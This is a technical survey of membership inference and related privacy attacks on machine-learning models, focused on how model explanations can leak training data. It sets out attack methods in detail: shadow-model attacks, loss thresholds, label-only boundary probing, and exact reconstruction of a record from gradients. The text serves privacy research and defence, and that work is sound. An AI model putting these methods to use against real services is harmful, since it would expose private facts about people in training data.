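# Membership inference attacks and privacy attacks that use model explanations

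## What membership inference asks and what an explanation reveals

In a membership inference attack, an attacker tries to find out whether a particular record was in a machine-learning model's training data. The attacker already has the record, which might be a patient's file, a photograph or a loan application. Researchers call the model under attack the target model. Records in its training data are members, and all other records are non-members.

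Many services that run such models also explain their predictions. A lender's website may return a decision and list how much income and debt affected it. These explanations help applicants and auditors, but they are computed from the trained model, so they may reveal information about its training data. *On the Privacy Risks of Model Explanations* (Shokri, Strobel and Zick, 2019) was the first extensive study of this risk. The difficulty, then and since, has been telling how much an explanation reveals beyond what the prediction already does.

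### The attack as a game

In *Privacy Risk in Machine Learning*, Yeom, Giacomelli and colleagues (2017) describe membership inference as a game between an attacker and a challenger, who represents the model's developer.

1. The challenger draws a training set at random from some population and trains the target model on it.
2. The challenger flips a fair coin. On heads, the challenger picks a record from the training set. On tails, the challenger draws a fresh record from the population.
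3. The attacker receives the record and access to the model, and guesses how the coin fell.

*Membership Inference Attacks From First Principles* (Carlini, Chien and colleagues, 2021) recasts the game as a choice between two worlds, one where the record was in the training data and one where it was not. The attacker looks at the model's output and decides which world more likely produced it.

Yeom and colleagues score an attacker by how much it improves on random guessing, which is right half the time. Their membership advantage is 2 × Pr(correct guess) − 1. This equals the true-positive rate (TPR), the share of members the attack correctly flags, minus the false-positive rate (FPR), the share of non-members it wrongly flags. An attack that does no better than guessing scores zero, and a perfect attack scores one. Differential privacy, a mathematical limit on how much one record can change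 the released model, caps this advantage.

Two papers can attack the same model and report very different risks because they pick the record differently. Salem, Cherubin and colleagues (2022) point out in *SoK: Let the Privacy Games Begin!* that a random pick measures the risk to an average person. If the attacker may choose the record, the game measures the worst case, because the attacker will choose an outlier that the model could hardly get right without having trained on it.

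### Why the answer can do harm

Revealing that someone's record was in the training data does harm when the people in that data have something private in common. If a hospital trains a model on its cancer patients to help choose a dose, anyone who learns that a neighbour's record was in the training data also learns the neighbour's diagnosis. *Membership Inference Attacks Against Machine Learning Models* (Shokri, Stronati and colleagues, 2016) gives a similar example. Membership in a dataset that includes both sick and healthy people reveals much less.

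Membership inference concerns the risk that a person takes on by letting a developer train on their data. It does not cover the broader risk from correlations that a model learns. For example, a model may learn that a visible trait is correlated with a genetic disease, and anyone can then apply the correlation to people who were never in the training data. No useful model can avoid this, since it has to work on people it was not trained on.

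The problem is older than its machine-learning form. Geneticists used to share pooled statistics from their studies on the assumption that an average over many people hides each of them. Homer, Szelinger and colleagues (2008), in *Resolving Individuals Contributing Trace Amounts of DNA to Highly Complex Mixtures*, showed that it does not. Their test runs through up to half a million positions in the genome at which people commonly differ. At each position j it takes the person's own value Yⱼ, which is 0, 0.5 or 1 depending on how many copies of a variant the person carries. It compares this value with the variant's frequency in the pool, Mⱼ, and in a reference population of similar ancestry, Popⱼ:

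Dⱼ = |Yⱼ − Popⱼ| − |Yⱼ − Mⱼ|

Dⱼ is positive where the person lies closer to the pool than to the reference. A single position proves next to nothing. Over s positions, however, the small shifts accumulate in the statistic

T = mean(D) ÷ (SD(D) / √s)

which stays near zero for an outsider and rises for someone whose DNA is in the pool. In laboratory mixtures of more than 40 people, Homer and colleagues identified every contributor without a false positive. They report success even where one person supplied less than 0.1% of the DNA. In two-person mixtures a parent's genotype was enough to pick out the child. They concluded that summary statistics do not mask who took part in a study, and in 2008 the US National Institutes of Health withheld public access to its aggregate genome databases.

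Attacks on machine-learning models require the same three things: a record, a published object computed from many records, and some idea of what that object would look like without the record. Attackers often get the third by training their own shadow models on similar data, where they know which records were used for training.

### Why average accuracy misleads

Take an attack with a TPR of 5% at an FPR of 0.1%. Its balanced accuracy, the share of correct guesses when half the candidates are members, is (0.05 + 0.999) / 2, or about 52%. That looks like a failure. But the attack makes very few false accusations, and for the people it flags this is what counts. The relevant quantity is precision, the share of flagged records that really are members. Jebreel and Sánchez (2026), in *Revisiting the LiRA Membership Inference Attack Under Realistic Assumptions*, compute it from the base rate π,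 the share of members among all candidates:

precision = π × TPR ÷ (π × TPR + (1 − π) × FPR)

The table sets this attack beside one with the same balanced accuracy that spreads its small edge evenly over everybody.

| | Selective attack | Diffuse attack |
|---|---|---|
| TPR | 5% | 52.45% |
| FPR | 0.1% | 47.55% |
| Balanced accuracy | 52.45% | 52.45% |
| Precision if 1 in 2 candidates is a member | 98% | 52% |
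| Precision if 1 in 10 is a member | 85% | 11% |
| Precision if 1 in 100 is a member | 34% | 1% |

In the last row, 1,000 of the 100,000 candidates are members. The selective attack flags 50 of them and 99 of the 99,000 non-members, so about a third of the candidates it flags are members. The diffuse attack has the same accuracy and advantage as the selective attack but is useless at any base rate.

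Carlini and colleagues found a related defect in a real attack. They trained an image classifier on 25,000 photographs from CIFAR-10, a standard benchmark, and ran the simplest attack available, which flags a record as a member if the model's loss (its error on that record) is low. The attack's balanced accuracy was 60%. However, only 48% of the records it rated most likely to be members, the 1% with the lowest loss, were members, while all of the 1% with the highest loss were non-members. The attack was good at recognising non-members, but at a false-positive rate of 0.1% it identified no members.

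The AUC is the chance that an attack scores a random member above a random non-member, so guessing gives 0.5. It has the same averaging problem because it covers every possible FPR, and more than half of it can come from rates above 50%, at which no sensible attacker would operate. Carlini and colleagues therefore recommend reporting the TPR at a fixed low FPR, such as 0.1% or 0.001%.

Researchers disagree somewhat over whether to report precision as well. Jayaraman, Wang and colleagues (2020), in *Revisiting Membership Inference Under Realistic Assumptions*, replace the game's fair coin with one that lands on "member" with probability p, and argue that p is usually far below one half. In an epidemic, for example, the members might be the patients one hospital admitted with symptoms, while the candidates are everyone in the city. Carlini and colleagues prefer to report the true-positive and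 false-positive rates because the base rate, p, may be unknown. The positions are compatible, since a reader with both rates can supply a base rate and calculate the precision.

An attacker in the field may also miss the FPR they aim for. Jebreel and Sánchez ran a strong attack that uses only predictions against image classifiers trained with ordinary precautions against overfitting. The attacker had to set the cut-off without seeing the target model's own scores, and aimed for an FPR of 0.001% but got 0.033% on average. Precision was 91% when one candidate in ten was a member and 67% when one in a hundred was, and it varied widely between target models. Someone flagged by such an attack can plausibly deny membership, though even a doubtful flag may lead to further investigation.

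### What the attacker knows and what the service returns

The running example is a loan application. The applicant submits an income, a level of debt and a number of missed payments. The lender's model f returns an estimated probability of default, here 0.62, and the lender declines anything above 0.5. The attacker has the details of someone who may once have borrowed from this lender and submits them as a new application to find out whether those details were in the training data. The submitted application is the explained record, whether or not it is a member of the training data.

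Papers commonly sort attackers by what they know about the model. In Salem and colleagues' terms, a white-box attacker has the model's weights, a black-box attacker can only send queries, and a grey-box attacker has partial knowledge, such as the architecture. Whatever the attacker knows, the service may return only the label ("declined") or also the score (0.62), and it may add an explanation to either.

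Oksuz, Halimi and Ayday (2026) argue in *SoK: Privacy Attacks on Machine Learning via Explainable AI* that the term "black-box" hides this second dimension. If the lender's model were linear, a single gradient explanation would reveal all its weights, and the attacker would be close to model extraction, which means copying a model through queries. The attacker would still technically be black-box, but the label wouldn't indicate how much the explanation had revealed.

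An explanation can reach an attacker by several routes. The lender may return it in answer to the attacker's own query, or the attacker may work it out from predictions. It may come from a letter meant for another applicant, in which case the attacker might also try to reconstruct that person's data (model inversion). An insider with access to the model and its training data can compute it. The lender may also have published an explanation of the whole model for anyone to download. Switching off the explanation page on the lender's website blocks only the first route.

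### The types of explanation

Most explanations in this literature are feature attributions, which score each input feature's influence on the prediction. The simplest is the input gradient, ∂f/∂xᵢ, the rate at which the default probability would change if feature i changed slightly. Sundararajan, Taly and Yan (2017), in *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks*, compare it to the coefficients of a linear model and point out that it can miss an important feature where the function is flat. For example, if the third missed payment already raises the probability to its maximum, an applicant with five has a gradient of zero for missed payments, even if those payments are the whole reason for the refusal.

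Their remedy, Integrated Gradients, accumulates the gradient along a straight line from a baseline application x′ to the actual one x:

(xᵢ − x′ᵢ) × ∫₀¹ ∂f(x′ + α(x − x′))/∂xᵢ dα

The attributions then sum exactly to f(x) − f(x′). If the baseline's probability of default is 0.02, the applicant's attributions might be +0.35 for missed payments, +0.30 for debt and −0.05 for income, which sum to 0.60.

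*SmoothGrad* (2017) addresses another defect of raw gradients, their visual noise. It adds random noise to k copies of the input and averages their gradients, (1/k) Σ ∇f(x + noise). *Grad-CAM* (2016), a method for image networks, uses the gradients that flow into the last convolutional layer to draw a coarse map of the regions that influenced the output. This is possible because the network's internal values in that layer still correspond to places in the picture. Grad-CAM doesn't apply to a table of three numbers, but a lender could use it on a photograph of the house that secures the loan.

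Other methods need no gradients. LIME, which Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin (2016), in *Why Should I Trust You?*, introduced, makes many altered copies z of the application and collects the model's answer to each. It then fits a simple linear model g by minimising Σ π(z) (f(z) − g(z))², where the weight π(z) shrinks with distance from the original, and a further penalty keeps g short. The coefficients of g are the explanation. SHAP comes from cooperative game theory. It measures how much the prediction changes when a feature joins a set S of other features, with absent features held at baseline values, and averages over every order of joining. With three features there are six orders. For d features, Ben Hmida, Sbeih and colleagues (2026), in *DeepLeak*, write the score of feature i as

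Σ over S of [ |S|! (d − |S| − 1)! / d! ] × [ f(S with i) − f(S) ]

A counterfactual explanation is a changed version of the application that receives a different decision. It is typically the nearest such version, the x′ that minimises distance(x, x′) subject to decision(x′) ≠ decision(x), and it contains no scores. An example is "With $4,000 less debt you would have qualified." A counterfactual used to advise a person what to change is called recourse.

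Influence-based examples are the training records that most affected the prediction, so the applicant would see the files of earlier borrowers. These records are all members of the training set, and Shokri, Strobel and Zick found that training records often appear in the explanations of their own predictions. A global surrogate is a simple model, such as a small decision tree, that the lender publishes to imitate f over all applications rather than to explain a single decision.

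### Marginal leakage

An attack can use an explanation and succeed without owing its success to the explanation. Oksuz and colleagues take as the correct baseline the same attacker without the explanation, and the difference between the two is the marginal leakage:

marginal leakage = M(output, explanation, K, Q) − M(output, K, Q)

M is a measure of success, such as the true positive rate at a 0.1% false positive rate, K is the attacker's background knowledge, and Q is the number of queries. Everything else has to stay fixed, but many studies also change the query strategy or the attack's design when they add the explanation.

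Suppose that an attack on the lender's scores identifies 5% of members at an FPR of 0.1%, an attack on the attributions alone identifies 4%, and an attack on both identifies 6%. The marginal leakage from the attributions is one percentage point, much less than the 4% alone would suggest. We should expect this kind of overlap. Shokri, Strobel and Zick argue that when attributions vary widely across features, the record tends to be near the model's decision boundary, where the prediction is uncertain and the loss is high. An attacker can already infer much of this from the score.

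The answer also depends on what the service returned before it added explanations. If the lender sends only the word "declined", the same attributions can give an attacker far more new information. With Integrated Gradients, an attacker who knows that the baseline scores 0.02 could even recover the model's score by adding the attributions' sum of 0.60 to get 0.62.

The query budget also matters. LIME needs only the model's answers, and Ribeiro and colleagues give a running time for 5,000 altered copies of an input. An attacker who can send the lender that many applications and see the scores can compute the explanation without the lender's help, so the lender's version mainly saves queries. The attacker can't compute influence-based examples this way, because that requires the training records.

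## What theory says about membership leakage

A model that does better on its training data than on new data leaks membership through its predictions alone. Theory quantifies this leak, which is the baseline for any claim about explanations.

### The simplest attack and the generalisation gap

Yeom and colleagues analyse an attack that needs one query and no shadow models. The attacker submits a record, compares the model's prediction with the true outcome, and guesses "member" if they match. To attack the lender's model this way, the attacker must know whether the person repaid the loan.

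The attack's TPR is the share of members that the model gets right, which is simply its training accuracy. Its FPR is the share of non-members that the model gets right, which is its accuracy on new data. The membership advantage, TPR minus FPR, therefore equals the generalisation gap, the difference between the two accuracies. When half the candidates are members,

attack accuracy = ½ + ½ × (training accuracy − test accuracy)

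If a model is 100% accurate on its training data and 75% accurate on new data, an attack that only checks whether a single prediction is correct has an accuracy of 62.5%. An explanation-based attack that reaches 62% on the same model reveals no more about membership than that check does.

The result extends to any loss with a maximum value B. The attacker guesses "non-member" with probability loss/B, and the advantage is the gap in average loss divided by B. Yeom and colleagues also give a formula for models that predict a quantity, such as a drug dose, with normally distributed errors. If the errors spread twice as widely on new records as on training records, the advantage is about 0.32, which corresponds to 66% accuracy.

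A wide gap proves that the model leaks, but not that anyone can identify a member with confidence. In the first example, the attack wrongly flags 75% of non-members. If one candidate in a hundred is a member, only 1.3% of the candidates the attack flags are members.

A small gap proves even less, because it is an average. Suppose that 1% of borrowers have finances so unusual that the model predicts their outcomes correctly only if it trained on them. For the other borrowers, its predictions are correct 90% of the time, whether or not it trained on them. The gap is then one percentage point and the attack's accuracy is 50.5%, but the attack is always right about the unusual borrowers. The gap in accuracy also doesn't reflect the model's confidence. A model that is right about everyone has no gap, but it may assign a probability of 0.99 to members' outcomes and 0.8 to non-members' outcomes.

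A model can reveal which records it was trained on without overfitting. Yeom and colleagues prove this with a rigged training algorithm. For each training record, it uses secret keys to derive several meaningless-looking inputs and a label for each, and it makes the model return those labels for those inputs. An attacker who knows the keys can derive the same inputs for a candidate record and check the labels. With ten keys and two possible labels, a non-member passes by chance about one time in a thousand. The model behaves normally on ordinary records, so its generalization gap hardly changes. Yeom and colleagues trained image classifiers this way and lost very little accuracy. An honest lender would not do this, but the construction rules out any general proof that a small gap means privacy.

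### When the loss is all an attacker needs

The loss carries more information than a right or wrong answer, since it also reflects the model's confidence. Under certain assumptions it carries everything the model can reveal about membership. Sablayrolles, Douze and colleagues (2019), in *White-box vs Black-box*, make two of them. First, training is random, and the probability that it ends in the weights θ is proportional to

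exp(−total loss of θ on the training data ÷ T)

where the "temperature" T sets how random the training is. Second, each candidate record is a member with probability λ, independently of the others.

The attacker then asks how much likelier the observed weights are if the record z was in the training data. Adding z multiplies the weight given to θ by exp(−ℓ(θ, z)/T), where ℓ(θ, z) is the model's loss on z. It also changes the constant that makes the probabilities sum to one, but that constant is the same for every θ. So the model's weights enter the comparison only through the loss on z. For an attacker who knows the other training records, the result is

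Pr(member) = σ( (τ(z) − ℓ(θ, z)) / T + log(λ / (1 − λ)) )

where σ(u) = 1/(1 + e⁻ᵘ). An attacker who doesn't know the other records averages this expression over the possibilities.

The threshold τ(z) is roughly the loss that z typically has under models that did not train on it. For example, suppose a loan record has a loss of 0.05, with T = 1 and λ = ½. If models not trained on the record typically have a loss of 0.04 on it, the probability of membership stays at about 50%, because the record is easy to predict even without training on it. If their typical loss is 2, the probability rises to 88%.

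This theorem supports a separate loss threshold for each record. But people often cite it as showing that a loss threshold is optimal, and Shokri, Strobel and Zick cite it for an attack that applies one threshold to all records. A common threshold is optimal only if τ is also the same for every record, which is unlikely in a dataset with both ordinary and unusual borrowers. This helps explain why a common threshold identified no members at a low FPR when Carlini and colleagues tried it on CIFAR-10, where the records with the lowest loss were mostly easy ones.

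Suppose the theorem's assumptions hold, and the attacker knows the loss and can estimate τ(z), for example with shadow models. Then an explanation computed from the weights has no marginal leakage, because even the full weights would not help. But as Shokri, Strobel and Zick point out, an attacker may not know the true outcome, which is needed to compute the loss, and the explanation can then substitute for the loss.

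Researchers disagree about how far the assumptions hold. Suri, Zhang and Evans (2024) show in *Do Parameters Reveal More than Loss for Membership Inference?* that the conclusion fails for stochastic gradient descent, the usual way to train a neural network, because the optimal attack there requires the weights. Their own attack uses inverse-Hessian vector products, which depend on the curvature of the loss around the trained weights. This reopens the possibility that an explanation reveals something the loss does not, but doesn't establish it, because a feature attribution describes how the output responds to the input, while the curvature in their attack concerns the weights.

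### What differential privacy guarantees

Differential privacy limits what any attack can achieve, whatever the attacker knows, and it does so for every record. A training algorithm M satisfies (ε, δ)-differential privacy if, for any two datasets D and D′ that differ in one record and any set E of possible models,

Pr[M(D) ∈ E] ≤ e^ε × Pr[M(D′) ∈ E] + δ

Smaller values of ε and δ mean more privacy. Developers usually achieve this with DP-SGD, a training method that clips each record's gradient and adds noise.

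The limit on membership inference follows from a suitable choice of E. Fix a record z, let D contain it and let D′ lack it, and let E be the set of models that would lead the attacker to flag z. The left side is then the probability that the attacker flags z when it is a member, which is the TPR. The probability on the right is the FPR. Hence

TPR ≤ e^ε × FPR + δ

Applying the same argument to the models that do not lead to a flag gives a second limit, TPR ≤ 1 − e^(−ε) × (1 − δ − FPR). *Hyperparameters in Score-Based Membership Inference Attacks* (2025) states both limits and notes that together they are equivalent to the definition of differential privacy, so an algorithm satisfies (ε, δ)-differential privacy exactly when no test can exceed either limit.

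The middle column below applies these limits at an FPR of 0.1% with δ = 0.00001.

| ε | Highest TPR from ε and δ alone | Highest TPR if the guarantee follows a Gaussian curve |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.27% | 0.24% |
| 2 | 0.74% | 0.48% |
| 4 | 5.5% | 1.5% |
| 8 | 99.97% | 7.8% |

At ε = 8 the first inequality allows a TPR of 298%, which is no limit, and the second barely helps. The reason is that a single pair (ε, δ) describes an algorithm poorly. A fuller description is the trade-off curve, which gives the highest TPR that any attack can reach at each FPR. For an algorithm that adds Gaussian noise to a statistic, one number μ fixes the whole curve:

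TPR ≤ Φ(Φ⁻¹(FPR) + μ)

Here Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. *Gaussian DP for Reporting Differential Privacy Guarantees in Machine Learning* (2025) tabulates μ for common values of ε and δ. For ε = 8 and δ = 0.00001, μ is 1.67, which gives the 7.8% in the last row. A developer who reports only "ε = 8" may therefore be understating the protection considerably. The smaller figures hold only if the algorithm has a Gaussian curve, which ε and δ alone do not establish.

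With δ = 0, the ratio of TPR to FPR lies between e^(−ε) and e^ε, as *On Choosing the μ Parameter in Gaussian Differential Privacy* (2026) sets out. This ratio determines precision. If one candidate in a hundred is a member, an attack that flags a candidate can raise the probability of membership from 1% to at most 2.7% when ε = 1, 36% when ε = 4, and 97% when ε = 8.

Limits on advantage look much weaker. Yeom and colleagues proved that advantage cannot exceed e^ε − 1, but at ε = 1 this is 1.72, which excludes nothing because advantage is never above 1. *Membership Inference Attacks and Defenses in Federated Learning* (2024) reports that later work lowered the bound to 1 − e^(−ε)(1 − δ), or 0.63 at ε = 1, and then to (e^ε − 1 + 2δ)/(e^ε + 1), or 0.46. Salem and colleagues describe this last bound as the tightest known. At ε = 4 it still permits an attack with 98% accuracy, while the same privacy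 guarantee holds the TPR to 5.5% at an FPR of 0.1%. For values of ε in this range, the guarantee therefore protects more against confident accusations of membership than against high average accuracy.

An experiment can appear to break these limits if its members and non-members come from different sources. Suppose a hospital in one city trains a model and the researcher draws the non-members from a hospital in another city. The attacker can do well by working out which city's patients the model was trained on, without learning anything about a particular patient. Salem and colleagues analyse a game of this kind and prove that the attacker's advantage is at most the sum of two parts, one for ordinary membership inference and one for property inference, which means learning a general fact about the training population. Differential privacy does not limit property inference. A researcher who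 tests explanations using non-members from elsewhere could likewise mistake a difference between populations for leakage about individuals.

### How the attacks imply one another

Membership inference is a narrow goal. A lender may worry more about attribute inference, in which an attacker who knows part of a borrower's record tries to infer a hidden feature, such as missed payments. Yeom and colleagues measure attribute inference by how much more often the attacker is right about members of the training set than about people from the general population. Like membership inference, this measure excludes what the attacker could infer from correlations that hold across the population.

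An attacker with a successful attribute inference attack can easily build a membership inference attack from it. The attacker takes a complete record, hides one feature, and uses the attribute attack to guess it. If the guess is right, the attacker declares the record a member. The two attacks have exactly equal advantages, so a model that resists membership inference also resists attribute inference.

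The reverse construction, which turns a membership attack into an attribute inference attack, loses some of the advantage. The attacker picks one of the m possible values of the hidden feature at random, completes the record with it, and runs the membership attack on the result. If that attack returns "member", the attacker reports the value. The random pick is right once in m times, so the attribute advantage is the membership advantage divided by m, assuming that the known part and the hidden feature together determine the record. The attribute advantage is therefore half the membership advantage for a feature with two values, and only 2% of it for a feature with fifty. As a result, resistance to attribute inference gives a weaker assurance of resistance to membership inference.

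Reconstruction is harder to compare with membership inference, because researchers usually study it with a stronger attacker. *Reconstructing Training Data with Informed Adversaries* (Balle, Cherubin and Hayes, 2022) considers an attacker who knows the model's weights, the training algorithm and all but one of the training records. Few real attackers know this much, but a defence that works against this attacker also works against those who know less.

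Against simple models, such an attacker can recover the missing record with arithmetic alone. In a logistic regression fitted without a penalty, the loss gradients of all the training records sum to zero at the final weights, so the missing record's gradient is the negative of the sum of the known records' gradients. This gradient contains the record's features multiplied by the model's error on it, and a separate entry for the intercept that equals the error. Dividing the feature entries by the intercept entry recovers the features exactly. An attacker without the weights could get them from a gradient explanation and the model's score.

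An attacker who can accurately reconstruct a missing training record can also infer membership using the same information. Given two candidates for the record, the attacker chooses the one closer to the reconstruction. This works whenever the reconstruction error is less than half the distance between the candidates. A model that resists informed membership inference therefore also resists accurate reconstruction.

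Salem and colleagues either proved an implication or built a counterexample for every pair of goals. Their strongest attacker chooses two training sets that differ in one record, then tries to tell which one was used. Differential privacy addresses this threat.

| Protection against | Also limits | Does not limit |
|---|---|---|
| Telling apart two datasets that differ in one record | Membership inference and attribute inference; reconstruction too, if the attacker starts with many possibilities | Property inference |
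| Membership inference on random records | Attribute inference, at the same advantage | Telling datasets apart; informed reconstruction; property inference |
| Attribute inference | Membership inference, at up to m times the advantage | Telling datasets apart; informed reconstruction; property inference |
| Informed reconstruction | Membership inference, but only through a very large factor | Telling datasets apart; property inference |

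Protection against membership inference can fail to prevent reconstruction, even though reconstruction reveals more, because the two games assume different attackers. In the membership game, the record is random and the attacker knows only the population, whereas the attacker in the reconstruction game knows the rest of the training data. If the membership attacker also knows the rest of the data, protection against membership inference does imply protection against reconstruction.

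The "very large factor" in the last row is the number of possible records. If the lender's records can take ten million different values, a membership attack with an advantage of 0.5 yields a reconstruction attack with an advantage of only 0.00000005. So in practice, a developer who has ruled out reconstruction has learned nothing about whether membership attacks would succeed.

Balle and colleagues also show how much differential privacy is needed to prevent reconstruction. If the attacker's best guess without seeing the model succeeds with probability κ, training with ε-differential privacy limits the chance of success with the model to κ × e^ε. This limit has the same form as the one on the TPR. When the best blind guess succeeds once in a million times, ε = 8 still limits the chance of reconstruction to 0.3%. But if the attacker has already narrowed the record down to two equally likely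 candidates, κ is ½ and ε = 8 guarantees nothing. So a value of ε too large to prevent membership inference can still prevent reconstruction of a photograph, because the attacker starts out knowing very little about it.

The two goals are the same when the attacker has only two candidate records. Suppose one has a prior probability of 73% and the other 27%. An attacker who ignores the model and names the likelier record is right 73% of the time. Balle and colleagues prove that if no attacker can use the model to do better than this, for any such pair of records and any remaining data, then training satisfies differential privacy with ε = 1.

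Recent work tightens these results with the full trade-off curve, which *Unifying Re-Identification, Attribute Inference, and Data Reconstruction Risks in Differential Privacy* (2025) uses to treat several kinds of attack together. As *Gaussian DP for Reporting Differential Privacy Guarantees in Machine Learning* describes, the table of TPR limits above also applies to attribute inference and reconstruction. If the FPR is read as the attacker's chance of success before seeing the model, the listed TPR is an upper limit on their chance after seeing it. For example, an attacker who could already guess a borrower's exact income 0.1% of the time would succeed at most 7.8% of the time at ε = 8 under a Gaussian curve, whereas κ × e^ε gives no limit in this case.

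### Which explanations keep the guarantee

Differential privacy still holds after any later calculation that does not use the private data again, a property known as post-processing. Let g be the procedure that turns a model into an explanation. An attacker who sees only the explanation flags a record for only some explanations. The models that lead to a flag form a set, and the definition of differential privacy already covers every set of models. The same argument applies if g produces a thousand explanations at once, so the lender can explain as many decisions as it likes without weakening the privacy guarantee for the people in the training data.

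The condition is that g uses nothing private except the model. Oksuz and colleagues write an explanation as φ(f, x; R), where f is the model, x is the explained record and R is any other resources, such as a reference dataset. Input gradients need no R, and neither does a counterfactual that the lender finds by searching over the model's answers. LIME needs none either if it draws its altered copies of x from public information.

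Influence-based examples fail the condition most plainly, because R is the training data and the service returns records from it. If a borrower's file appears in an explanation with probability p when it was in the training data, and never otherwise, the definition requires p ≤ e^ε × 0 + δ, so δ must be at least p, however large ε is. A service has the same problem if it shows real borrowers as prototypes, or offers the nearest real borrower with a different decision as a counterfactual. Training the model with differential privacy does not prevent this.

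A private reference set leaks less visibly. Suppose that the lender uses Integrated Gradients and takes the average of its past borrowers as the baseline. For a linear model with weights wᵢ, the attribution of feature i is

wᵢ × (xᵢ − average of feature i)

Anyone who knows the weights can solve for the average. Homer and colleagues used the same kind of statistic, exact averages over a private group, to identify individual DNA donors. Using a public or invented baseline avoids exposing the private average.

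In *Model Explanations with Differential Privacy*, Patel, Shokri and Zick (2020) treat the reference data as a second private dataset with its own privacy budget. Their method fits a local linear model to the reference records and adds noise at every step of the fit. Each explanation uses the records again, so the privacy losses accumulate. By simple addition, 1,000 explanations at ε = 0.01 each give a total ε of 10. Sharper accounting gives a lower figure, but the total still grows with every new query to the data. If the reference set is part of the training data, as Patel and colleagues say it often is, this privacy loss adds to the loss from training.

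Adding noise to explanations is a poor substitute for training the model privately. If the model was trained without differential privacy, the ε that Patel and colleagues can guarantee for the training data grows in proportion to the number of reference records. With a million records and ε = 0.01 per explanation, the guaranteed ε is on the order of 10,000, which provides no protection. They also show that this bound cannot be improved much in general. A sufficiently unstable training algorithm could produce a model that labels everyone "approve" if one particular borrower was in the training data and "decline" otherwise, and any useful explanation of that model would reveal whether the borrower was included.

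The guarantee also covers only the people whose data was used in training. A loan applicant may not be one of them. In that case, an attacker who obtains the applicant's explanation letter and infers their income from it does not break the lender's guarantee about its training data.

An argument similar to post-processing applies to models without any privacy guarantee. An attacker who holds the weights can compute gradients, Integrated Gradients or a counterfactual unaided, so releasing them leaks nothing more to that attacker. An explanation that draws on private data can still reveal more. An attacker who sees only scores can do nearly as well against the lender's three-feature model, because four queries, one for the original application and one with each feature slightly raised, give a close approximation to the gradient. If the lender rounds its scores to two decimal places, the small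 differences disappear, and an exact gradient would give the attacker new information.

Differential privacy limits the total success of an attack, with or without explanations, but it doesn't separately limit the marginal leakage from explanations. Suppose that the lender trains with ε = 4 and that an attack on its decisions alone finds 0.5% of members at an FPR of 0.1%. Attributions from the same model could raise this to as much as 5.5%, a marginal leakage of five percentage points. Experiments are needed to determine how much of that increase a real attacker would achieve.

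## Experiments on attacks that use only a model's predictions

Attacks that use only predictions are the baseline for measuring how much additional information an explanation leaks. These attacks have become much stronger since 2016, so an explanation that seems to leak a lot compared with an early attack may add little to a recent one.

### The shadow-model attack

Shokri and colleagues built the first membership inference attack on machine-learning classifiers. It assumes the service returns a probability for every class. The attacker trains a second model, the attack model, to recognise members of the training set from those probabilities.

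1. The attacker collects data similar to the target model's training data and trains several shadow models on different parts of it. If a commercial service trained the target model, the attacker can use the same service.
2. The attacker queries each shadow model with its own training records and marks the outputs "in". The attacker then queries it with an equal number of records it was not trained on and marks those outputs "out".
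3. The attacker trains an attack model to tell "in" from "out", with a separate one for each class.
4. The attacker sends the candidate record to the target model once, and passes the probabilities to the attack model for the record's true class.

In the best-known test, Shokri and colleagues used shopping histories. Each record showed which of 600 products a customer had bought, and the task was to assign the customer to one of 100 shopping styles. They uploaded 10,000 records to Google's Prediction API and to Amazon's machine-learning service, neither of which disclosed how it built its models, and trained 20 shadow models for the attack. In the median class, 94% of the records that the attack flagged as members of the Google model's training data were members. For the Amazon model with default settings, the figure was 74%. The attack missed almost no members for either model.

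These figures are precisions, although the paper's introduction calls them accuracies, and they apply when half the candidates are members. Over all classes, the attack on the Google model had a precision of 93.5% and a TPR of 99.4%, which implies an FPR of about 7%. If only one candidate in a hundred were a member, about 13% of the flagged records would be members.

To show how much of this success required shadow models, the table compares the attack on Google-trained models with the simplest attack from the previous section, which flags a record if the model predicts it correctly. The last column is calculated from the two accuracies.

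| Data (number of classes) | Training accuracy | Test accuracy | Precision, shadow-model attack | Precision, checking for a correct prediction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Census income (2) | 84.8% | 84.2% | 50.3% | 50.2% |
| Handwritten digits (10) | 98.4% | 92.8% | 51.7% | 51.5% |
| Purchases (2) | 99.9% | 98.4% | 50.5% | 50.4% |
| Purchases (10) | 99.9% | 86.6% | 55.0% | 53.6% |
| Purchases (20) | 100% | 78.1% | 59.0% | 56.1% |
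| Purchases (50) | 100% | 69.3% | 86.0% | 59.1% |
| Purchases (100) | 99.9% | 65.9% | 93.5% | 60.3% |
| Visited locations (30) | 100% | 67.3% | 67.8% | 59.8% |
| Texas hospital stays (100) | 66.8% | 51.7% | 65.7% | 56.4% |

The shadow models add almost nothing when there are few classes, but they add a great deal when there are 50 or 100 shopping styles. Shokri and colleagues suggest that a model with more classes has to store more about its training data to tell them apart, and it also returns more numbers for an attacker to examine. A model with two classes returns essentially one number, which leaves more room for an explanation to add information. The lender's model is of this kind. Its closest match in the table is the census model, where the attack did no better than guessing.

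Overfitting does not explain all the differences in leakage. On the 100 shopping styles, Amazon's default model had a generalisation gap of 47 percentage points, against 34 for Google's, yet Amazon's leaked less.

The attacker also needs data for the shadow models, and Shokri and colleagues tested two ways of generating it. In the first, the attacker knows only how common each product is and draws each feature independently. Precision on the Google model fell to about 80%. In the second, the attacker knows nothing about the data, so they start from a random record, change some features, and keep the changes if the target model's confidence in a chosen class does not fall. Precision was about 90%, but the attack found only 53% of members. Each generated record took 156 queries on average, so the 30,000 records required about 4.7 million queries. The method failed on some shopping styles with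 few customers in the training data, where precision was under 10%.

The shadow-model attack looked weaker in later tests. Jayaraman and colleagues reran it with five shadow models on a related set of purchase records, and about 67% of the records it flagged were members. Yeom and colleagues found that a simple threshold on the loss was nearly as accurate. The attack is therefore an obvious but weak baseline for judging explanations.

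### Attacks that see only the label

Suppose the lender returns only "declined", without the model's confidence scores. When Shokri and colleagues cut a purchase model's output down to the predicted label, the accuracy of their attack, which sent one query per record, fell from 92% to 66%. But an attacker who sends many queries per record can recover much of the information in the withheld scores.

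Choquette-Choo, Tramèr and colleagues (2020) demonstrated this in *Label-Only Membership Inference Attacks*. They measure how far a record lies from the decision boundary, the line at which the model's answer changes. In a logistic regression with weights w, this distance follows directly from the score p:

distance = log(p / (1 − p)) ÷ ‖w‖

If the lender's model is a logistic regression whose weight vector has length 2, the applicant with a default probability of 0.62 has log-odds of 0.49 and is 0.49 / 2, or about 0.24, from the decision boundary. An applicant with a probability of 0.9 is 1.10 from it. The attacker sees neither score, but can alter each application until the decision flips and measure the change. Because the weight vector's length is the same for every applicant, ranking declined applicants by distance gives the same order as ranking them by score.

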